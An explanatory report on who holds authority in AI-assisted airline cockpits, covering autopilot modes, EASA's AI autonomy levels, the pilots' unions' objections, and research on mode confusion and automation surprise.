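# Pilots' understanding of who is in charge in an AI-assisted cockpit, and confusion between manual and AI-assisted intervention

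## Pilots, autopilots and AI assistants in the cockpit

An airline cockpit has two pilots and systems that can fly the aircraft, warn of danger or, more recently, recommend what to do next. Most of the time these don't conflict. When they do, a mixture of law, airline procedure and software determines which command to follow. Aviation rules have no set name for this order of precedence among captain, air traffic controller, warning systems, automation and AI, so it is called the "procedural hierarchy" here. Specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment and with each other, care about it because pilots sometimes misunderstand it, and people have died as a result.

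Accident investigators have decades of material on conventional automation, but research on AI in the cockpit comes mainly from simulators, surveys, interviews and regulators' papers. Outsiders learn about particular AI products mostly from trade magazines and from the makers, who have a commercial interest in promoting them.

*Safety behaviours* (2019), a course booklet from Australia's Civil Aviation Safety Authority (CASA), describes how cockpits became more complex and automated. By the mid-1970s the average airliner had more than 100 cockpit instruments and controls. Pilots kept making errors, so designers added more automation, which then had to be monitored. This was a problem because people are, in CASA's words, "notoriously unreliable at monitoring systems".

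### Two pilots and four systems

Airline crews divide the work between a pilot flying and a pilot monitoring. The pilot flying looks after the flight path, either by moving the controls or by giving the autopilot its instructions. The pilot monitoring watches the instruments and the other pilot, talks to air traffic control, reads the checklists and speaks up when something drifts. (Checklists go back to 1935, when two test pilots forgot to release a lock on the control surfaces of Boeing's Model 299 bomber and died in the crash.)

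The roles of pilot flying and pilot monitoring don't depend on rank. The captain and first officer usually swap them from one flight to the next, and the captain stays in command in either role. So even without automation, "who is in charge?" can have two answers, because the first officer may be flying the aircraft while the captain monitors and has final authority. In a single-pilot aircraft, one person does both jobs.

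Four systems do most of the automatic flying, and passengers tend to lump them together as "the autopilot".

- The flight management system is the planner. The crew enters the route, the aircraft's weight and the forecast winds, and the system works out a path over the ground, a profile of heights and a set of speeds.
- The flight director turns a target into steering cues, usually a pair of bars on the main display that show how far to pitch and bank. The target may come from the flight management system, or from a heading or altitude that the pilot has dialled in. The flight director moves nothing. A pilot can follow the bars by hand or ignore them.
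- The autopilot follows the same guidance by moving the control surfaces.
- The autothrottle, which Airbus calls autothrust, sets engine power to hold a speed or a level of thrust.

Crews mix manual and automated control. With the autopilot off and the autothrottle on, the pilot steers with the stick while a computer controls engine thrust, so "flying manually" may describe only part of what is happening.

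### Modes and the mode display

Each of these systems has several modes, or operating states, each with its own target and rule for reaching it. In altitude hold, the autopilot pitches the aircraft to stay at one height. In vertical speed mode, it pitches to keep a chosen rate of climb or descent. In heading mode, it banks towards a compass heading that the pilot sets with a knob. In navigation mode, it follows the route from the flight management system, and on most airliners turning the heading knob has no effect on the aircraft's path.

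The automation also changes modes on its own. Suppose the crew sets a target altitude of 10,000 feet and selects a climb mode. Near that altitude, the automation switches to a capture mode, which gradually levels the aircraft off, and then to altitude hold, without the crew selecting either one.

The crew tracks all this on the mode display, or flight mode annunciator, a strip of abbreviations along the top of each pilot's main screen. It has separate columns for thrust, lateral path and vertical path, and it shows whether the autopilot is on. Active modes are green. Armed modes, which wait for some condition before they take over, are white on Boeing types and blue on Airbus. A box typically appears around a new mode for about ten seconds, usually with no sound, so many airlines have their pilots read the changes aloud. Pressing a button on the panel only requests a change, and the display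 shows whether the automation accepted it.

Before an ordinary landing, for example, an aircraft might be flying level at 3,000 feet on autopilot, in heading mode and altitude hold. The controller clears the crew to approach using the instrument landing system (ILS), which consists of two radio beams from the airport, one along the runway's centreline and one along the descent path. The pilot flying presses the approach button, and two armed modes appear on the display. When the aircraft meets the centreline beam, the lateral column changes from heading to localiser and the aircraft turns to line up with the runway. A little later, the vertical column changes from altitude hold to glideslope and the nose drops. The pilot monitoring checks each change against the expected sequence.

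That "ought" comes from a mental model, a term CASA uses for a pilot's picture of the aircraft's status and situation. Good displays make that picture clearer. In an automated cockpit, it must also include what the automation is doing, why, and what it will do next. A pilot who mistakes an armed glideslope mode for an active one expects the aircraft to be descending when it has not begun to.

### Settings, warnings and learned behaviour

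An autopilot flying an instrument landing system (ILS) approach only carries out a setting. Forrest (2026), a working airline pilot, uses this example in *Artificial intelligence* to illustrate what automation is. Forrest points out that if nobody intervenes, most aircraft will follow the beam into the ground, or into another aircraft that has taxied onto the runway, because no part of the system monitors the runway.

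Warning systems compare measurements with limits and alert the crew when something is out of bounds. Some only inform, as with a caution light for low hydraulic pressure. Others issue commands, such as a ground proximity warning to "pull up" or a collision avoidance instruction to climb or descend. Most leave the flying to the pilot.

Engineers traditionally wrote the logic for all of this by hand, such as a rule that sounds an alarm when the height is below one value and the sink rate is above another. An AI-based system built on machine learning gets its behaviour from data instead. A clear example is PilotEye, a traffic detector from the Swiss company Daedalean and the US avionics maker Avidyne. A camera films the sky ahead, and a neural network (software whose output depends on a huge number of adjustable values) picks out aircraft, birds and parachutes from a few pixels. It can detect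 gliders that carry no transmitter, although nobody wrote a rule for what a glider looks like. According to *Daedalean PilotEye*, an article from the US Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), Daedalean records video on flights over different regions and uses it to tune the network in its laboratories. The company's chief executive, Bas Gouverneur, says there are "millions of parameters", too many for a person to trace how they affect the result, and no lines of code to check against requirements.

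PilotEye does not go on learning in the air. Daedalean fixes the network before installation, and the same input always produces the same output. Cote (2025), in *Why the Aviation Industry Is Taking a More Cautious Approach to A.I*, reports that deterministic AI of this sort is where the industry's attention lies. The AOPA article goes a step further and concludes that the system is "always predictable", which seems too strong. An identical picture gives an identical answer, but no camera films the same sky twice, and neither pilot nor engineer can read off from the parameters what a slightly different sky will produce. A pilot can look up, at least roughly, how an autopilot captures an altitude. With a trained network the pilot has to rely on test results instead: how often it found the glider, and in what visibility. (PilotEye's performance drops as visibility does.)

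PilotEye is both a warning system and a learned one, so these categories overlap. Forrest conflates what a machine does to the flight with where its behaviour came from, saying that automation repeats a task, whereas AI analyses a situation, suggests a change of plan and in extreme cases takes over. But hand-written software can also choose a plan and take over, and PilotEye, though learned, only points out traffic. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) defines AI more broadly still. *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a set of slides by Waller, an agency representative, includes knowledge-based reasoning systems and regression analysis alongside computer vision. A product can therefore count as AI in Europe even if people wrote its rules.

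During the same approach, another aircraft might taxi onto the runway. The pilot monitoring sees it and calls out, and the pilot flying disconnects the autopilot, adds power and climbs away. This is manual intervention, because the pilots decided and flew without the system's help. If a camera with a trained network detects the aircraft instead, and the pilot flying climbs away because an alert sounds, that is AI-assisted intervention. The term also covers a climb that the system begins and the pilot supervises. The pilot's hands may make the same movements whether a colleague or an alert prompts the climb, but when it is an alert, the decision rests on a machine's output, and the pilot needs some idea of how good that output is.

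The runway example goes back to simulator trials that Forrest recalls from the 1980s, when researchers were developing the head-up display, which puts flight data on a glass plate in the pilot's line of sight. The researchers placed an aircraft on the runway without telling the pilots. Several pilots landed on top of it and said afterwards that they had never seen it. Forrest has no doubt that AI would have detected the aircraft and issued an alert. That may be right, but Forrest cites no test of it, and a pilot whose attention is elsewhere could still miss an alert.

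### Cockpit AI in late 2026

Regulators keep certifying new automation, and the language used to describe it can suggest learning where there is none. *Embraer’s Autoland-Equipped Phenom 300EV Obtains Triple Certification* (Daleo, 2026) reports the arrival on another business jet of Garmin Autoland, an emergency system that can land an aircraft without help from a pilot. Plane and Pilot's *Teaching Garmin Autoland To Think Like A Pilot* credits Garmin's engineers with making the system "think like pilots think", but the article describes decision trees and algorithms that give different weights to factors such as weather. In November 2026, news came that an automatic takeoff system for an airliner, the Embraer E195-E2, had been certified. *Brazil Certifies Embraer’s Auto Takeoff System for E195-E2* (Daleo, 2026) repeats Embraer's description of the system as "software-driven", a term that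 applies to any modern autopilot and gives no reason to think the system learned from data.

Officials also blur the distinction between autopilots and AI. *AI and Pilots… Can both go together?*, an opinion piece from Malta's air accident investigation bureau (BAAI), quotes an Airbus A320 captain as saying, "We are not flying planes but managing them". The bureau links the remark to the rapid growth of AI, but an A320 captain mostly manages an autopilot and a flight management system, which the bureau itself says have been standard for decades.

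PilotEye has probably come closest to approval of any learned system, but its expected certification date keeps slipping. *The AI co-pilots set to feature on general aviation aircraft first* (Hughes, 2023) reported that Avidyne was aiming for US certification that year. By June 2025, the target was the end of 2025, with two of four audits complete (AIN, 2025). According to CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*, EASA's AI programme manager, Guillaume Soudain, then described an AI-based traffic detector, presumably PilotEye, as a possible certification for early 2026. In autumn 2025, AOPA wrote that no safety-critical AI had yet been certified in civil aviation. It is unconfirmed whether PilotEye has been certified since.

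Part of the problem is that there is no settled method for approving AI assistants in the cockpit. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a US government report, describes uncertainty over how to use machine learning in aircraft and how to certify it with confidence. Europe is still writing its rules. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that EASA published its first proposal in November 2025 and closed the comment period in March. In September 2026 the agency had not yet responded to the comments, and a further proposal will have to adapt the general standards to each area of aviation. EASA also released a new version of its guidance for comment in June, with levels ranging from assistance to advanced automation.

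Even so, Siff (2026), in *AI Comes to the Cockpit*, counted more than a dozen firms working on AI-related cockpit products and found some already on sale in general aviation, which is roughly private and light-aircraft flying. Products on sale are not necessarily certified, because an app on a private pilot's own tablet generally needs no approval as aircraft equipment.

Several AI systems for the cockpit have been demonstrated or flight-tested. *Flight Trials with AI-Based Digital Co-Pilot Successfully Conducted* (2025), from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), describes the first crewed flights of DARWIN, a European project whose digital co-pilot is meant to reduce workload. The crews tried it in simulated emergencies. DLR (2025) has also studied how AIR-DA, an assistant that helps pilots follow controllers' instructions, affects workload and situational awareness. Researchers at Stanford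 University (2026) took a tool for diagnosing emergencies from the simulator into a Learjet 25. AirPro News' *Dassault Aviation Flight-Tests Sovereign AI on Rafale Fighter* (2026) covers flights with two AI cockpit algorithms that Dassault intends for a 2030s version of the jet. Honeywell has demonstrated the AI functions of its Anthem flight deck to pilots and called the feedback very positive, according to NBAA (2025). Airbus is working on an extra source of position data that might allow automatic landings at airports without advanced ground equipment, which Mobility Engineering's *How Airbus is Developing Artificial Intelligence for Future Cockpits* (2026) describes as "far from commercial certification".

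FOR-DEC AI, from the company Kairos Aeroespacial, is also a demonstrator, but it advises on decisions, whereas PilotEye detects objects. FOR-DEC is a memory aid for crews deciding under pressure, and stands for facts, options, risks, decision, execution and check. Kairos Aeroespacial's *FOR-DEC Operational Decision-Support System*, an undated brochure for investors and partners, uses smoke in the cockpit as its example. The crew would establish the facts (where the smoke is coming from, how far the airports are), list options such as the nearest runway or a longer one further away, and weigh the risks of each. Then they would decide, carry out the plan and check that it was working. The software is supposed to guide them through these steps while it analyses operational data. It is compatible with electronic flight bags, the tablets on which crews keep charts and manuals.

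The brochure describes the decision step as "Select optimal response strategy", without specifying who selects. Kairos Aeroespacial has been firmer elsewhere. Ryan quotes its line that "the pilot remains the decision-maker", and the company wants crews to be able to trace the software's reasoning. Kairos also cites validation in an Airbus A350 simulator but gives no results, and it is still seeking funding for certification. It doesn't explain how the AI works, which could be a trained model or something closer to an electronic checklist with good data behind it.

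In September 2026 FOR-DEC AI was among ten finalists in the "AI Olympics", a contest at EASA's AI Days conference in Cologne that had no bearing on certification. EASA accepted the first 50 entries to arrive and offered the top ten a place at the event, where attendees voted on the medals.

Other systems are still mostly plans. *SyberJet Unveils AI-Assisted Cockpit System* (Ryan, 2026) describes a flight deck for single-pilot light jets that will include an AI assistant called SyberPilot. SyberJet plans to start flight tests in 2027 and hopes to certify the first aircraft in 2032. SyberJet test pilot Jason McCrea expects the automation to anticipate the pilot's needs and to be intuitive enough that pilots no longer need extensive avionics training to fly with it.

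## Who has authority when pilot, controller and machine disagree

SyberJet hopes to offer automation that anticipates a pilot's needs. Such automation will sometimes propose or begin an action before the pilot has decided anything. Whether the pilot must accept the action, may refuse it or has to act quickly to stop it depends on the procedural hierarchy, which is the set of rules for whose command governs each kind of decision in each condition of flight.

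The definition needs these conditions because no single ranking of pilot, controller and machine holds for a whole flight. In normal cruise, the crew flies the height and heading that the controller assigns. If the collision avoidance system then commands a climb, the crew should climb even if the controller says to descend. This kind of conflict ended in a mid-air collision over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002. If a fire breaks out later in the flight, the captain can turn towards an airport without waiting for the controller's permission.

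### Authority, control, responsibility and advice

Authority is the right to decide, act or overrule someone. The person or machine flying the aircraft at a given moment has control. Responsibility is the duty to answer for the outcome. Advice is a recommendation the recipient is free to reject.

People probably use "authority", "control" and "responsibility" interchangeably because a captain who is hand-flying has all three. But they can easily be divided. When the first officer flies, the captain has authority without control. When the autopilot flies, it has control, but the pilots are responsible for where the aircraft goes. In an aircraft with Garmin Autoland, a passenger may press the button that starts an emergency landing, and so has authority over that one decision without a pilot's responsibility for the outcome.

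Advice is also easy to confuse with authority, control and responsibility. A controller who mentions that a nearer airport has a long runway is giving advice, but when the same controller assigns a heading, the crew needs a reason to refuse because the controller has authority. Flight director bars are advice, but the same guidance controls the aircraft when it is sent to the autopilot. An airline engineer who wrongly assures a crew over the radio that a warning is false has not given an order, but may still be held responsible for the advice.

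Eding Yi, in the World Economic Forum's *AI in aviation* (2026), also distinguishes the ability to make a decision from the right to make it. A system may be able to choose a new route without having permission to do so. More troubling for pilots is Yi's warning that a person may be formally responsible without the time, information or technical means to control the outcome.

### Four questions for any action

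A complete hierarchy has to cover an action from beginning to end, which means answering four questions:

1. Who may start it?
2. Who may veto it?
3. What happens if nobody responds?
4. How does control go back afterwards?

Rules usually cover the first two, at least roughly. Silence gets less attention, although it can completely change what a system does. Suppose an on-screen message proposes a new route and offers "accept" and "reject" buttons. One design waits indefinitely for an answer, while another counts down from thirty seconds and then turns the aircraft. A pilot who ignores the message while busy with a checklist has refused the new route in the first design and accepted it in the second.

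In Yi's example, a thunderstorm blocks the route of an autonomous air taxi over a city while communications are failing and another aircraft is entering the same corridor. Yi asks whether the onboard AI, a remote operator or air traffic control should decide what to do next. Naming one of them would leave other questions open. If the remote operator has the veto, the aircraft also needs a rule for interpreting the operator's silence when the radio link is down, because silence could mean either that the operator has no objection or that the signal was lost.

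The return of control needs its own rule too. After an automatic manoeuvre, a system might go back to the earlier route, hold its present heading, or disconnect and leave the pilot to fly. Yi wants operators to treat a handover as "a governed event, not an invisible technical transition". Yi also suggests sorting decisions in advance into those a machine may make alone, those that need human confirmation, and emergency decisions that people review afterwards. No international rulebook contains this proposal yet.

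### The pilot in command

The basic legal rule on authority predates all of these systems. Under the International Civil Aviation Organization's (ICAO) rules of the air, Annex 2 to the Chicago Convention, the pilot in command has final authority over the aircraft while in command. The pilot is also responsible for operating it according to those rules, "whether manipulating the controls or not", but may depart from them when safety makes that absolutely necessary.

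US law is similar. Under 14 CFR 91.3, the pilot in command is directly responsible for the operation of the aircraft and has final authority over it. In an emergency that requires immediate action, the pilot may deviate from the operating rules as far as the emergency demands, and must send the regulator a written report if asked.

A captain has final authority but can't disregard controllers in ordinary flight. A US rule, 14 CFR 91.123, requires pilots to follow clearances and instructions unless they obtain an amended clearance, face an emergency or are responding to the collision avoidance system. The captain's authority is partly a reserve power, used when following the normal order of precedence would be dangerous.

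These rules give one person authority and responsibility even when someone or something else is controlling the aircraft, so they work well for autopilots. They establish who has the final say, but not how much a machine may initiate by itself. They also assume that the pilot is conscious and able to respond.

### EASA's levels

EASA has tried to define the machine's role in Issue 02 of its Concept Paper, published in March 2024 as non-binding guidance for companies that want approval for machine-learning systems. EASA starts from a model that Parasuraman and colleagues published in 2000, which divides a task into acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting. It then asks which of these the system does and how far the human user can intervene.

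- **Level 1A** systems gather, organise or predict information. PilotEye would presumably belong here.
- **Level 1B** systems help a person choose between options. The choice may be as small as accepting or amending a suggested radio frequency.
- **Level 2A** systems also act, while the pilot can check every decision and intervene in every action. One of EASA's examples is an assistant that configures the aircraft for landing. EASA rates the pilot's authority as full.
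- **Level 2B** systems make some decisions with relative independence and can redistribute tasks during the flight. The example is a virtual co-pilot in an aircraft with a reduced crew. The pilot can still intervene in every action, but has only partial authority.
- **Level 3A** systems decide and act, and a person can override them only when safety or security requires it, after an alert. EASA imagines someone supervising a fleet of drones who can end one drone's flight.
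- **Level 3B** systems operate with no human user involved.

The right to start an action begins to pass from the pilot to the machine at Level 2 of this scale, but the pilot keeps a broad veto through 2B, a narrower one at 3A and none at 3B. At 2B, the system may begin a turn that the pilot has not approved, though the pilot can still stop it. In a busy cockpit, stopping an action already under way can feel very different from approving it beforehand.

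EASA's guidance isn't entirely consistent. In the overview, the user carries out all actions at Level 1, but in a later note EASA accepts that a Level 1 system may act automatically and considers this irrelevant to the system's level. EASA also defines authority as an "ability" to decide without the other party's approval, which blurs Yi's distinction between being able to decide and being entitled to.

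A bigger limitation for pilots is that EASA assigns each system the highest level it reaches, and that level never changes in flight. An assistant that can redistribute tasks in cruise but only displays information on approach would still be classed as 2B on approach, so the pilot couldn't use its level to work out who has authority at that moment. The pilot would need to know the allocation pattern, EASA's term for the set of tasks the system has at a given time. Designers define the patterns in advance for a 2A system, but a 2B system's pattern can change during the flight.

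EASA's 2B example shows why this could be confusing. During a descent, the system manages speed while the pilot handles attitude and trim and "does not interfere" with the throttles. But Level 2 also requires that the pilot be able to intervene in every action the system takes. Presumably the pilot should leave the throttles alone until something goes wrong, and must judge when that is.

How much authority a system has is also separate from how much damage its failure could do. EASA will initially refuse machine-learning components at levels A and B, the two most demanding assurance levels for aircraft software, which apply where an error could have catastrophic or hazardous effects. This restriction might well block a virtual co-pilot that flies an airliner before anyone decides how much authority to give it.

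### Drafts, dates and the AI Act

EASA is still changing the levels. Its June 2026 draft, a proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper, extends the guidance to Level 3, where the user may be remote or absent. It also covers more techniques, including reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which reasons from stored knowledge. Comments on the draft closed on 12 August. EASA (2026), a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities, also lists a Level 0, which is not in Issue 02, for AI that gathers and analyses information without direct contact with a user or any link to a decision.

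*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the opening chapters of Issue 03, describes two kinds of oversight for Level 3. In remote oversight, a person intervenes when the system raises an alert. In delegated oversight, a separate "operational oversight system" imitates a watchful human. According to the post, EASA also proposes to lower the required assurance by one level for AI that demonstrably makes operations safer, but never for the most catastrophic failures.

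Binding rules are being developed separately. Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, from November 2025, contains draft specifications for trustworthy AI. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (2025) quotes the notice's aim of preparing for "AI-based assistance and AI-human teaming", which correspond to Levels 1 and 2. In Halldale's training-press article *Navigating the Runway*, EASA explains that it would classify systems by their level of authority and also adjust the requirements according to safety impact. It would also bar safety-related systems from continuing to learn in service.

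Neither document had become a final rule by September 2026. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* gave 2026 as the date for the NPA's follow-up proposal. However, according to EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023), the agency was already applying its first two concept papers to manufacturers' certification projects through special conditions, which are requirements for a particular design.

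It is unclear when pilots will work with an approved Level 2 system. In the Halldale article, Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, says EASA expects no approvals at Level 2 or 3A before 2035, and the first at 3B in 2050. He doesn't cite a document for this, and EASA's own comments in the article contain no such dates. Waller's slides on the roadmap date its present phase, which includes rulemaking and work on advanced automation, to 2024–2027, which is compatible with 2035 but doesn't confirm it. EASA has previously expected simpler systems to be approved too early. Dubois (2024), in *EASA Gears Up For First Level 1 AI Certification Next Year*, reported Soudain's view that a Level 1 system could be certified in 2025. A year later, Soudain was talking about early 2026.

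Most of the EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, doesn't apply directly to aircraft equipment. But Article 108 of the Act amends the EU's basic aviation regulation so that future aviation rules must take account of the Act's requirements for high-risk AI. EASA wrote NPA 2025-07 in response to those requirements.

One of them, Article 14, concerns human oversight. According to SAIG's summary, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use, with measures that suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. The article also covers automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The Act calls for constraints that the system cannot override, and for ways to help a supervisor decide whether and how to intervene, but only "where appropriate". In Principle's *Human oversight of AI systems* takes this to mean that lawmakers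 didn't intend to impose these measures on every high-risk system.

That leaves EASA to work out what oversight means in an aircraft. Article 14 includes the power to stop a system, but when an AI system flying an aircraft is stopped, somebody has to take control immediately, without the time to think that someone stopping a factory machine usually has. Delegating oversight to a second computer raises a different problem, because Article 14 requires oversight by natural persons. EASA may have some room here, since aviation rules need only take the requirement into account, but delegated oversight still seems hard to reconcile with it. Amendments to the Act from the European Parliament and Council of the EU (2026) also mean that application dates in older guides may no longer be correct.

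### The pilots' objection

Pilots' unions want a firmer limit than EASA does. The European Cockpit Association (ECA) and the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA) set out their case in a joint position paper, ECA and IFALPA's *Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation*. Their argument has roughly four premises:

1. Pilots remain responsible for the outcome of decisions made with AI.
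2. People who answer for an outcome must keep a matching degree of control, understanding and authority.
3. If an AI system shares in decisions, it may be unclear who is liable, and people may act to avoid blame when they should be looking for the best outcome.
4. AI copes badly with unforeseen situations. Outside the conditions it was designed for, it may stop responding or invent a solution without warning.

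The unions conclude that AI should present options, never a fixed outcome, and show how it selected them and its confidence level in them. The pilot should then choose an option, or none, and start any action. In the Halldale article, ECA goes further and cautions against rules that could be read as giving AI operational authority, "even limited", in safety-critical settings.

EASA accepts the first premise for Levels 1 and 2, where it regards accountability as unchanged. The second premise, that accountability requires matching authority, is persuasive because it would be unfair to blame a captain for something the captain could neither understand nor prevent. But the captain's authority can match that accountability without being exclusive. A captain already answers for landings that the first officer flies, and for an autopilot that changes modes on its own. ECA and IFALPA write in their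 joint paper that an AI system's authority should be commensurate with that of "any normal aircraft system". Normal aircraft systems have some authority, so this standard doesn't clearly rule out giving an AI system some too.

ECA's stricter position has to rest on the other two premises. The premise about blame is plausible, but the unions offer no evidence for it, and it is also an argument against the AI they would accept. A pilot who rejects an option marked "94% confidence" and then has an accident will face questions about that choice, especially if investigators can reconstruct what the display showed, as the unions want. Whether the premise about unforeseen situations holds depends on the technology, which ECA seems to recognise, because it limits its warning to "the current level of technological maturity".

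EASA's alternative is to give the system partial authority and let the pilot override it. This only works if the pilot has time to notice what the system is doing, understand it and reverse it. EASA concedes that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests that regulators ask whether the expected human role is realistic in abnormal operations. The dispute largely depends on the answer. If pilots can use the override in practice, a 2B system could satisfy the unions' second premise. If they can't, the unions are right to object, because pilots would be blamed despite having an override they couldn't use.

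### When the pilot cannot respond

An incapacitated pilot is the hardest case for a ban on machine authority. The ban does little harm when a second pilot can take over, but in a single-pilot aircraft there may be nobody else on board who can fly. The ban is meant to protect the pilot's control and understanding, which an unconscious pilot does not have. If nobody could fly and the system could only present options, the aircraft would continue until it ran out of fuel.

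Garmin Autoland shows that regulators will accept a machine that takes over from an incapacitated pilot. A passenger can activate it, or it can activate itself when it detects signs that the pilot can no longer fly. It appears to be conventional software, so it has no AI level in EASA's scheme, and ECA's warning about AI doesn't apply to it. A machine-learning system with the same powers would probably count as Level 3, since an unconscious pilot can't intervene. It would face questions about authority that Autoland avoids, even though the aircraft would behave the same way.

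It can be difficult to know whether a pilot is really incapacitated. In December 2025 a Beechcraft King Air lost cabin pressure over Colorado and Autoland engaged by itself. The system broadcast automated radio messages reporting pilot incapacitation, but according to the operator, Buffalo River Aviation, both pilots were conscious and wearing oxygen masks. They decided to leave Autoland engaged, which the operator described as a use of their emergency authority under 14 CFR 91.3, and the aircraft landed safely near Denver. Autoland controlled the aircraft throughout the descent, but the pilots kept authority and responsibility, while the controllers had reason to believe that nobody on board could exercise either.

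### One diversion at four levels

Suppose an engine fails on a twin-engine airliner in cruise. Airport A is 20 minutes away and has a short, wet runway, while Airport B is 35 minutes away and has a long, dry one. An AI-based system compares them and ranks B higher. The table shows how the diversion might work at four of EASA's levels. The first two answers largely follow from Issue 02. The levels alone don't determine the answers on silence and handback, so those are examples of what a designer might choose.

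| Level | Who may start the diversion? | Who may veto it? | What if nobody responds? | How does control go back? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | The pilot. The system only recommends B. | The pilot, by ignoring the recommendation. | No diversion. The autopilot keeps following the old route. | The AI never had control, so there is nothing to hand back. |
| 2A | The pilot chooses B, then the system enters the route and begins the descent. | The pilot, at any step. | The system repeats its alert and waits for a choice. | The pilot disconnects the system, or it hands over at a fixed point before the approach. |
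| 2B | The pilot or the system. The system may turn towards B and inform the pilot. | The pilot, including after the turn has begun. | The system continues towards B and keeps alerting the pilot. | The pilot takes back tasks one at a time and confirms each transfer. |
| 3A | The system. | A supervisor, after an alert, if safety or security requires it. | The system flies to B and lands. | The supervisor takes over if ready. Otherwise the system keeps control until after landing. |

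The controller's role is much the same at every level. The crew, or whoever is supervising the aircraft, declares an emergency, and the controller clears other traffic and provides information about the airports. The controller can recommend A but cannot veto B. At 3A, the controller also needs to know whether to talk to the supervisor or to the aircraft.

Giving the AI less authority doesn't necessarily make it safer when the crew fails to respond. An airliner flying on one engine usually can't stay at its normal cruising height. At 1B, if a distracted crew doesn't respond, the autopilot may try to hold that height while the aircraft loses speed. At 2B, the AI system might already have begun a safe descent.

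Suppose the captain smells smoke, which the system has no sensor for, and wants to land at A because it is closer. At 1B and 2A, the captain chooses A. At 2B, the aircraft may already be turning towards B, so the captain has to stop the turn and take back the navigation task before entering a new route. At 3A, a supervisor on the ground could order the change, but would first have to learn about the smoke from someone on board.

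## How pilots misunderstand what the automation is doing and who is in charge

To stop an unwanted turn towards Airport B, a captain must notice the turn, recognise that the AI system began it and know that a pilot may cancel it. Pilots can make an error at any of these steps. The everyday names for these errors overlap, so a test question for each helps to tell them apart.

- Mode confusion is a wrong belief about the system's operating state. *Which mode would the pilot say is active, and is it?* A captain with mode confusion thinks the system is still only recommending Airport B when it is already flying there.
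- Authority confusion is a wrong belief about whose command governs, even when the pilot knows the system's state. *If the pilot and the system want different things, which one does the pilot think must give way?* Here the captain knows that the system is turning the aircraft, but wrongly believes that pilots may not interrupt it.
- Automation surprise is an event. *Did the aircraft just do something the pilot didn't expect, or fail to do something the pilot did expect?* The captain looks up from a checklist and finds the aircraft banking.

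A pilot can hold a mistaken belief for minutes before being surprised, and sometimes is never surprised. Pilots who aren't confused can also be surprised, for example when a sensor fails.

Researchers have studied mode confusion and automation surprise since at least the early 1990s, mostly in conventional automation, using accident reports, simulator experiments and pilots' own accounts. Authority confusion isn't an established term, and hardly anyone has measured it separately. One airline pilot writes in Air Facts Journal that the pilot in command remains the final authority but operates complex systems "that he is no longer expected to understand", which is a likely source of authority confusion.

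### Comparing the autopilot with the pilot's model of it

Computer scientists have defined mode confusion more exactly. They describe the autopilot as a state machine, which is a list of possible states and the events that lead from one to another, and the pilot's mental model can be described the same way. Rushby (2002), in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, runs both state machines on the same events and looks for a point where they diverge.

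Rushby's example comes from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew two-hour missions in DC-9 and MD-88 simulators. One crew was level at 2,100 feet when the controller cleared it to climb to 5,000. The captain set 5,000 feet, which armed the altitude capture, and chose a climb of about 2,000 feet per minute. Just after 4,000 feet, the autopilot switched to capture mode to begin levelling off and disarmed the capture function, which was no longer needed. A tenth of a second later, the captain turned the vertical speed wheel to about 4,000 feet per minute. This returned the autopilot to a plain climb, with no capture armed to level the aircraft at 5,000 feet.

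```
EVENT                  AUTOPILOT                  PILOT'S MENTAL MODEL

                       climbing,                  climbing,
                       capture armed              will stop at 5,000 ft
                            |                          |
aircraft nears              v                          |
5,000 ft               levelling off,                  |  (no change)
                       capture disarmed                |
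                            |                          |
pilot turns                 v                          v
speed wheel            climbing,                  climbing,
                       NO LIMIT                   will stop at 5,000 ft
```

As the aircraft climbed through its assigned altitude, the captain said, "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm." The aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet. The captain was wrong about the cause, because the altitude capture had armed and then disarmed itself. The only sign was that one abbreviation had disappeared from the mode display.

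The two machines agree only when the pilot expects the climb to stop whenever the capture is armed or the autopilot is already levelling off, and not otherwise. Rushby gave this condition to a program that tries every possible sequence of events, and the program found the captain's sequence in 0.24 seconds. It also found that a repair proposed by other researchers would create a new mismatch. After some further changes, the program searched all seven remaining states and found no disagreement.

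Rushby doesn't claim that this simplified autopilot matches the real DC-9 or MD-88. The method can show that a design would mislead a pilot who has a plausible mental model of it, but not how many pilots have that model.

Bredereke and Lankenau (2004), in *Safety-Relevant Mode Confusions*, offer a stricter definition, which also allows for what the user can see and hear. Call the system's behaviour, as the user perceives it, S, and the behaviour the user's mental model allows M. There is no confusion as long as two conditions hold:

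- traces(S) ⊆ traces(M). A trace is a sequence of events, so the system never does anything the model rules out.
- failures(S) ⊆ failures(M). A failure is a trace together with events that the system may refuse afterwards, so the system never refuses to do something the model says must happen.

Bredereke and Lankenau call a failure of either condition an automation surprise, or a mode confusion if the difference matters for safety. This wording obscures a delay that appears in their own small example. The machine and the model diverge after the second input, but the user sees an unexpected output only after the fourth. In this report's terms, the confusion begins at the second input and the surprise comes at the fourth.

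They also sort mode confusions by cause. The user may not know how the system works, or may know but simplify it for the task at hand and leave out a detail that matters. The user may miss an event, perhaps through distraction. Or the user may know the rules and see every event, but lose track of the current state.

### When knowing the rule isn't enough

Degani and Heymann show in *Pilot-Autopilot Interaction* that these misunderstandings can have causes other than gaps in pilots' knowledge. Suppose an autopilot is climbing to 9,000 feet and starts its capture at 7,000. At 8,500 feet, the controller tells the crew to go back down. If the pilot sets 8,000 feet, the aircraft descends and levels off there. If the pilot sets 6,000, the aircraft keeps climbing with no altitude limit.

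The outcome depends on whether the new altitude is above or below the height at which the capture began. According to Degani and Heymann, neither the manual nor ground school covered this rule. But even pilots who knew it couldn't have applied it, because the starting height varied from climb to climb and the display neither showed nor recorded it.

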